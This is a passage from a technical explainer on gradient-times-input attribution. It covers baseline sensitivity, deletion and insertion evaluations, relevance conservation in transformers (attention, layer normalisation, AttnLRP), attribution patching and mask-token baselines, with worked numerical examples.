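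Insertion rankings were much steadier, but this was because they depended mostly on images unlike the network's training data. An insertion test starts from one such image, made of pure filler. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's last hidden layer, and found that about 80% of the insertion score came from unfamiliar images. The test therefore rewards methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data in that layer. On a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, the insertion rankings were less steady too.

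Subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove the problem. Kim and colleagues use DiffID because they argue that the difference cancels biases from altering the images. Picard and colleagues tried the same difference, under the name Symmetric Relevance Gain, with 10 fillers and 12 methods, and the rankings still changed. Kim and colleagues don't state their filler, so it's hard to tell whether it favoured the blurred baseline in their experiment. They also compute scores for the predicted probability, which may suit their tests because those track the network's confidence. When they used the raw class score instead, their method's DiffID fell in all nine combinations of dataset and network.

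None of the fillers that Picard and colleagues tried was both uninformative and familiar, and those that removed more information made the images more unfamiliar. Using a generative model to paint in a plausible replacement can restore the evidence that the deletion test removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the test removes the snow first and the generative model paints in more snow. Picard and colleagues propose an image optimised so that the network's last hidden layer is close to zero. It achieved a better compromise between removing information and keeping images familiar than the standard fillers, but it differs from model to model.

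Despite those limits, the results of Kim and colleagues count modestly against gradient times input. It scored below integrated gradients on DiffID for all nine image combinations, and on all three ImageNet networks in ROAD, a removal test designed to keep the shape of the removed area from revealing the answer. A localisation test, which needs no filler, counted how often the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object. The rate was 49% to 53% for gradient times input and 56% to 63% for integrated gradients, though a network may have good reasons to use the background. On text, integrated gradients did better in three of four settings, but gradient times input had the highest score of any method in the table for the largest model.

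### A check for one's own model

A user can check how much the baseline matters for a particular explanation without running any of these tests. Changing the baseline from zero to $\bar x$ adds $m_i$ times the gradient to the score of feature $i$, where $m_i = -\bar x_i$. This is the input-shift formula again, and it needs no extra backward pass because the gradient is already available.

1. Write down the preprocessing, including the averages and standard deviations, and convert an input of zeros back to the original units. For a photograph, display it.
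2. Choose a plausible alternative, such as black instead of the average colour, or healthy values instead of the average patient.
3. Compute $m_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$ for every feature and add it to the scores.
4. Compare the two rankings, for example with a Spearman correlation and the overlap between the top features, and count the signs that changed.

The table does this for the red values of four normalised pixels, with the baseline changing from the average colour to black. The shift $m$ is 2.12 for each pixel.

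| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Score from average | Shift times gradient | Score from black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1.24 |
| B | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 1.06 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| D | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.40 | −0.85 | −1.25 |

Pixel C overtakes A, and B moves from last place to third with a positive score. The rank correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.6. There is no agreed threshold for how much change is too much. A claim that A mattered most fails here, but a claim that D lowered the output holds with both baselines.

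Changing the baseline reverses a score's sign when the feature's value lies between the old and new baselines and its gradient isn't zero, so the user can see which features are at risk before computing anything. For a normalised photograph, switching the baseline from the average colour to black reverses the sign for every colour value that is darker than average but not fully black. Anyone who colours positive scores red and negative ones blue should therefore name the baseline in the caption.

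One more forward pass, on the baseline, shows how close the scores come to completeness. A large gap means the gradient at the input poorly represents the gradients along the path to that baseline, so integrated gradients between the same two points would be a better choice. Any deletion test should include at least one filler value other than the baseline.

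## Gradient times input in transformer language models

Text has no pixel values to multiply by a gradient, but a language model converts it into numbers. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Most current language models are transformers, which mix information between tokens through attention. In attention, each position takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions, with weights that depend on the tokens. Between these steps, layer normalisation rescales each token's numbers, typically by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. The output to explain is usually a logit, the raw score that the model gives to one possible next token.

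### The score of a token

A token has hundreds or thousands of embedding numbers, and nobody wants a separate score for each. The usual token score adds them up. For token $i$ with embedding $e_i$, it is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient with respect to it:

$$R_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}.$$

The lookup can also be written as a sum. Let $o_i$ be a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is present and 0 for all others, and let $W_v$ be the embedding of vocabulary token $v$. Then $e_i = \sum_v o_{i,v} W_v$, and the chain rule gives

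$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_{i,v}} = W_v \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}.$$

For the token that is present, $W_v$ is $e_i$, so the gradient with respect to its one-hot entry equals the token's gradient times input score. The entry's value is 1, so multiplying by it leaves the score unchanged. The score is therefore both the sensitivity to the one-hot entry and the contribution of the embedding. Both interpretations use a baseline with no token at that position, which does not occur in training.

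Suppose someone adds the same vector $c$ to every embedding in the vocabulary and changes the model to subtract $c$ first. This is an input shift, so the gradients stay the same and each score changes by $c \cdot \partial f/\partial e_i$. The table shows two tokens with made-up embeddings of two numbers each.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Score | Score after adding $c = (2, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
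| "not" | (1, 2) | (3, −1) | 1 | 7 |
| "good" | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | 5 |

The shift reverses the ranking, although the model's output is the same for every sentence.

Some models, such as GPT-2 and BERT, allow this shift without any extra step because they add a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Adding $c$ to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves the sums, and therefore every activation, unchanged. Training could have produced either set of vectors. GPT-2 also uses its token embeddings to compute the logits, so the shift adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't affect probabilities or differences between logits. Scoring the sum of the two vectors avoids this particular ambiguity, but the scores then combine the effects of the word and its position.

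### Why the scores stop adding up

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, rewrote gradient times input as a relevance propagation rule, which let them check separately whether each part of a transformer conserves relevance. They found that attention and layer normalisation do not conserve it.

Attention causes problems for gradient times input partly because it multiplies token vectors by weights that also depend on the tokens. As with the function $x_1x_2$ earlier, gradient times input gives each factor of a product $ab$ a score of $ab$, so the scores sum to $2ab$.

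A tiny attention step shows the effect. Let two tokens have the values $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, and let a third token, the query, have the value $q = 1$. The output is

$$y = p_1x_1 + p_2x_2, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{q x_i}}{e^{q x_1} + e^{q x_2}}.$$

The weights are 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.762. Gradient times input gives 1.091 to $x_1$, 0.091 to $x_2$ and 0.420 to the query, which sum to 1.602. Ali and colleagues prove, under a simplifying assumption, that the excess over the output depends on twice the covariance between the vectors being averaged and the numbers that determine their weights. Here the covariance is 0.420, and 0.762 + 2 × 0.420 = 1.602. They expect the covariance to be nonzero in practice because the model calculates the weights from the same vectors.

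Normalisation has the opposite effect. For example, the function $f = x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ divides $x_1$ by the Euclidean length of the vector $(x_1, x_2)$. At (3, 4) the output is 0.6, but the scores are 0.384 and −0.384. Scaling both inputs by the same positive factor doesn't change the output, so the function is homogeneous of degree 0, and by Euler's theorem the scores sum to zero.

Layer normalisation also adds a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to prevent division by zero. According to Ali and colleagues, the scores going into the layer sum to the scores coming out multiplied by

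$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}}.$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.00001, the scores at a normalisation's input sum to about 1/100,000 of the sum at its output. This has been called "relevance collapse". Many language models apply a last normalisation before computing the logits, so the scores at its input sum to practically zero whatever the logit is. The scores of the original embeddings needn't sum to zero, because most transformers also carry each vector around the earlier normalisations and add it back afterwards. But the sum of these scores has no fixed relation to the output.

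### Two ways to repair the sum

Ali and colleagues fix both parts by treating the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor as constants, held at their values from the ordinary forward pass. Attention then becomes a weighted sum with fixed weights and normalisation becomes linear, so the scores add up across both. The code stops the backward pass from going through these two factors and then runs standard gradient times input, which takes no longer than the unmodified method.

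AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, passes relevance through the attention weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its rules. Wherever the network multiplies two numbers, each gets half of the product's relevance. The softmax that produces the attention weights has a separate rule, based on a first-order expansion. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), an activation function passes the relevance of its output to its input unchanged.

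These rules also amount to gradient times input with altered derivatives, the form that Ancona and colleagues found for LRP and DeepLIFT, so they still need only one backward pass. Halving the derivatives of a product $ab$ gives each factor $ab/2$. Replacing an activation function's derivative with the ratio of its output to its input passes relevance through the function unchanged.

The table shows the methods' results for the tiny attention step, whose output is 0.762. The last row shows how much the output falls when one of the three numbers is set to zero.

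| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.091 | 0.091 | 0.420 | 1.602 |
| Attention weights held fixed | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0 | 0.762 |
| AttnLRP | 0.493 | −0.007 | 0.105 | 0.591 |
| Effect of setting to zero | 1.031 | 0.031 | 0.762 | |

Only holding the weights fixed gives the right sum. You et al. describe AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally, but the softmax rule doesn't do so here, since the weights receive a relevance of 0.381 and pass on 0.210. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) acknowledges that AttnLRP relaxes strict conservation, and uses it anyway because it does well in faithfulness tests.

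The scores from unrepaired gradient times input have the sum furthest from the output, but they come closest to the effect of removing $x_1$ or the query. For $x_2$, AttnLRP is slightly closer. Holding the weights fixed gives the query a score of zero, although the output would be zero without it. Similarly, in the normalisation example, holding the divisor at 5 gives scores of 0.6 and 0 at (3, 4), which sum to the output. But setting $x_2$ to zero would raise the output from 0.6 to 1, so the effect of $x_2$ is −0.4, and its unrepaired score of −0.384 is close to that. For $x_1$, the repaired score of 0.6 is exact and the unrepaired score of 0.384 is too low.

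Such small examples don't show what happens over dozens of layers, where errors in attention and normalisation compound. Ali and colleagues tested their repair on transformers that classified film reviews, tweets, handwritten digits and molecules, and report that it beat the existing methods, including plain gradient times input, in most tasks. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) adds some support from images. It applied a relevance method to a vision transformer and measured whether the map falls on the object. The method scored 0.711 with the attention weights held constant and 0.624 with the full gradient passing through the attention block.

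### What the repairs depend on

The repaired scores depend on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. You et al. demonstrate this for AttnLRP with $x_1x_2x_3$ at the values 2, 3 and 4, where the output is 24. If the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, the half-and-half rule gives the scores 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Plain gradient times input gives each factor 24 in both cases. This equals the drop in the output when any one factor is set to zero, but the scores sum to 72.

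They also built two small attention networks without a softmax and trained them on shrunken handwritten digits. The networks computed the same function but grouped the multiplications differently, and their AttnLRP scores were not fully correlated. This shows that the rule breaks implementation invariance. It doesn't show that two working versions of the same language model would disagree, because a standard transformer has a softmax between the multiplications, so they can't simply be regrouped. Holding factors fixed also breaks implementation invariance, because the scores depend on which factor is treated as the weight. In $ab$, fixing $a$ gives all the credit to $b$, and fixing $b$ does the reverse.

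You and colleagues then compared the two repairs on BERT, a 2018 language model that they trained to classify film reviews. They measured how well each method's scores correlated with the effect of leaving out one token at a time. Holding the attention weights fixed gave a higher correlation than AttnLRP, and most of the advantage came from the middle and late layers. In the early layers, AttnLRP's rule for products could work better.

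AttnLRP did better in deletion and insertion tests, which change many tokens. This may be consistent with the leave-one-out result, because removing a word can have a very different effect after ten others have been removed. The leave-one-out result is more relevant to whether one particular word mattered.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, object that these methods leave out word order. A transformer that received only token embeddings would treat a sentence as an unordered set. Models therefore either add a position vector to each embedding, as GPT-2 does, or rotate the vectors that determine the attention weights, as many newer models do. Bakish and colleagues prove that ignoring the relevance of added position vectors breaks conservation. In terms of gradient times input, the score of the combined vector is

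$$(e_i + p_i)\cdot g_i = e_i \cdot g_i + p_i \cdot g_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the position vector and $g_i$ the gradient. A report that gives only the first term loses the second.

The method of Bakish and colleagues treats each input as a pair of a token and its position, and gives the position a separate share in every layer. They report that it beats AttnLRP on text and images, and that the position scores alone sometimes beat standard methods. When position vectors are added to token embeddings, moving a constant vector $c$ from one embedding table to the other changes the split between token and position by $c \cdot g_i$ without changing any activation, so the split is partly a matter of convention. Ali and colleagues score the combined vector, so their totals already include added positions. The method of Bakish and colleagues also discards negative contributions before its final sum, so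 the final scores no longer add up to the output, and a reader can't see when a word's position counted against it.

### A second prompt as the baseline

Researchers also use gradient times input on a model's internal activations to find which parts of the network produce a behaviour. The reference experiment is activation patching. Researchers run the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", replace one internal activation in the first run with its value from the second, and record how much the logit for "Paris" falls. Each component needs its own run, which is slow for a model with many thousands of components.

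Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If $a$ is an activation on the first prompt and $a'$ the same activation on the second, its score is

$$(a - a') \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}.$$

This is gradient times (input minus baseline), with the second prompt supplying the baseline. Adding a vector $c$ to the activation on both prompts, with the later layers adjusted to compensate, changes neither the difference nor the gradient. The calculation needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

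Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to score the connections between components and removed the lowest-scoring ones. Averaged over their tasks, what remained matched known circuits better than the results of slower methods. (A circuit is the part of a network responsible for a particular task.)

The estimate can still be wrong because it uses the slope at one prompt to predict the effect of a large change. A survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), describes an extension that applies integrated gradients to make the discovered circuits more faithful. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction that also accounts for how the slope changes.

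Relevance patching keeps the difference between the two activations and replaces the gradient with LRP's altered one. *RelP* (2025) compared the versions with the ordinary and altered gradients against activation patching, using 100 prompts in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. It tested eight models, from small versions of GPT-2 and Pythia to Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters. Relevance patching correlated better with the effects measured by activation patching, mainly for the outputs of the feed-forward blocks and for the running total of each token's vector. The comparison used only one type of sentence.

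An explicit baseline limits what the scores can show. In the example about the two landmarks, the word "The" has identical activations in both runs, so it scores zero at every layer, however the model uses it. The two prompts also have to align position by position, which is easy for short templates but hard for real text.

Tan and colleagues met this difficulty when they studied real errors by small language models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and tool use. The tool-use inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens. Instead of comparing two prompts, they compared two answers, applying AttnLRP to the difference between the logit of the wrong token and that of a better one. Substituting the better token had to put the model back on course, and the logit difference had to exceed 1. Only about 200 of 926 failures met both conditions. The scores were informative for some of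 these failures but not all.

Gradient times input still uses zero as the baseline for the embeddings when it is applied to the difference between two answers' logits, so a shift $c$ in the embeddings still changes each token's score. The change is $c$ times the gradient of the logit difference.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 task-model pairs, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method ranks a model's components. The test keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the activations of the rest with those from a second prompt, and measures how much of the model's original preference for the right answer over the wrong one remains. The score is the area under the curve of remaining preference against the share of components kept, from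 0.1% to 100%.

The team's method, Matryoshka Attribution, learns the ranking by training on this kind of replacement. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses secret test data, the version that ranks connections averaged 5.6, and the next entry scored 1.95. On the public test data, the method significantly outperformed every baseline the team tuned, whether it ranked components or connections. The baselines included gradient times input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP, all measured from the second prompt.

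The gap is large, but scores can go far above 1 because a partial circuit can prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does. A random ranking gets about 0.25. Large circuits also account for most of the area. The benchmark measures exactly what Matryoshka Attribution trains for, so a method that only takes a gradient is at a disadvantage. Stopping Matryoshka Attribution's training after the first gradient calculation gives gradient times (input minus baseline), evaluated on a partly replaced run. After one training step, the scores equal, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training corrects the ranking using the results of actual replacements.

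Results for integrated gradients were less favourable in a translation benchmark than in the text experiments of Kim and colleagues. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) computed attribution maps from two trained translation models, fed them into the attention of a smaller, untrained model and measured how much its translations improved. They tested translation from German, French and Arabic into English, and tried adding the map to the model's own attention scores, multiplying the two, averaging them and replacing one with the other.

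Maps from attention weights, value zeroing (which sets a token's value vector to zero inside attention) and gradient times activation at a hidden layer helped most. Gradient times input at the embeddings, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and plain gradients gave smaller and less consistent gains. Gradient times activation uses the same formula as gradient times input, so the difference between their results suggests that the choice of layer matters as much as the choice of method.

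The design favours attention, however. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce the maps and found that it reproduced attention maps most easily, and that the maps it reproduced best were also the ones that helped most. A map might therefore help because it resembles what a transformer would compute anyway. In the main experiments, the researchers also calculated the maps from the correct translation, so the maps could contain hints about it. They say their results are useful for comparing methods but not as ordinary translation scores. The results are weak evidence about which method describes the original model correctly.

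### A trained mask as the baseline

Scoring the tokens of a single prompt still requires a baseline to represent a missing word, and an embedding of zeros is a poor choice. In a model that normalises each vector before attention, shrinking an embedding to 1% of its length barely changes the normalised vector, so scaling the embedding toward zero doesn't gradually remove the word.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Guide Labs' Steerling-8B to restore text in which a special mask token had replaced anywhere from none to all of the tokens. The mask token's embedding therefore came to represent "no information here", so it can serve as a baseline. The researchers argue that a model trained only to predict the next token has no such input, and that using zeros or padding tokens as the baseline makes it extrapolate.

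Using the mask as the baseline also removes the sensitivity to shifts. Its embedding $m$ is in the same vocabulary table as the others, so adding $c$ to the whole table shifts $m$ too, and $c$ cancels in $(e_i - m) \cdot g_i$. In the example with "not" and "good", if $m$ is (1, 0) before the shift, the scores are −2 and 2 both before and after it. The score equals the gradient with respect to the token's one-hot entry minus the gradient with respect to the mask's. It estimates, to first order, how much the output would fall if the mask replaced the token.

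Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients from the mask embedding instead of this one-step version. They say the path runs through states the model was trained on, but that is true only of its two ends, since the model saw words and masks during training, not vectors partway between them. They define a token's importance as the change in the logit when the mask replaces that token, which integrated gradients generally doesn't equal when words interact. One extra forward pass per token would measure that change directly.

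The argument for using the mask token as a baseline depends on how the model was trained, so it doesn't apply to most existing language models. BERT's training also used a mask token, but selected only about 15% of the tokens for prediction at a time, so an input made mostly of masks is unlike those it was trained on. Masking tokens during fine-tuning can give an existing model a similar baseline, though Madsen and colleagues expect changes made then to give weaker guarantees than changes built into the original training.
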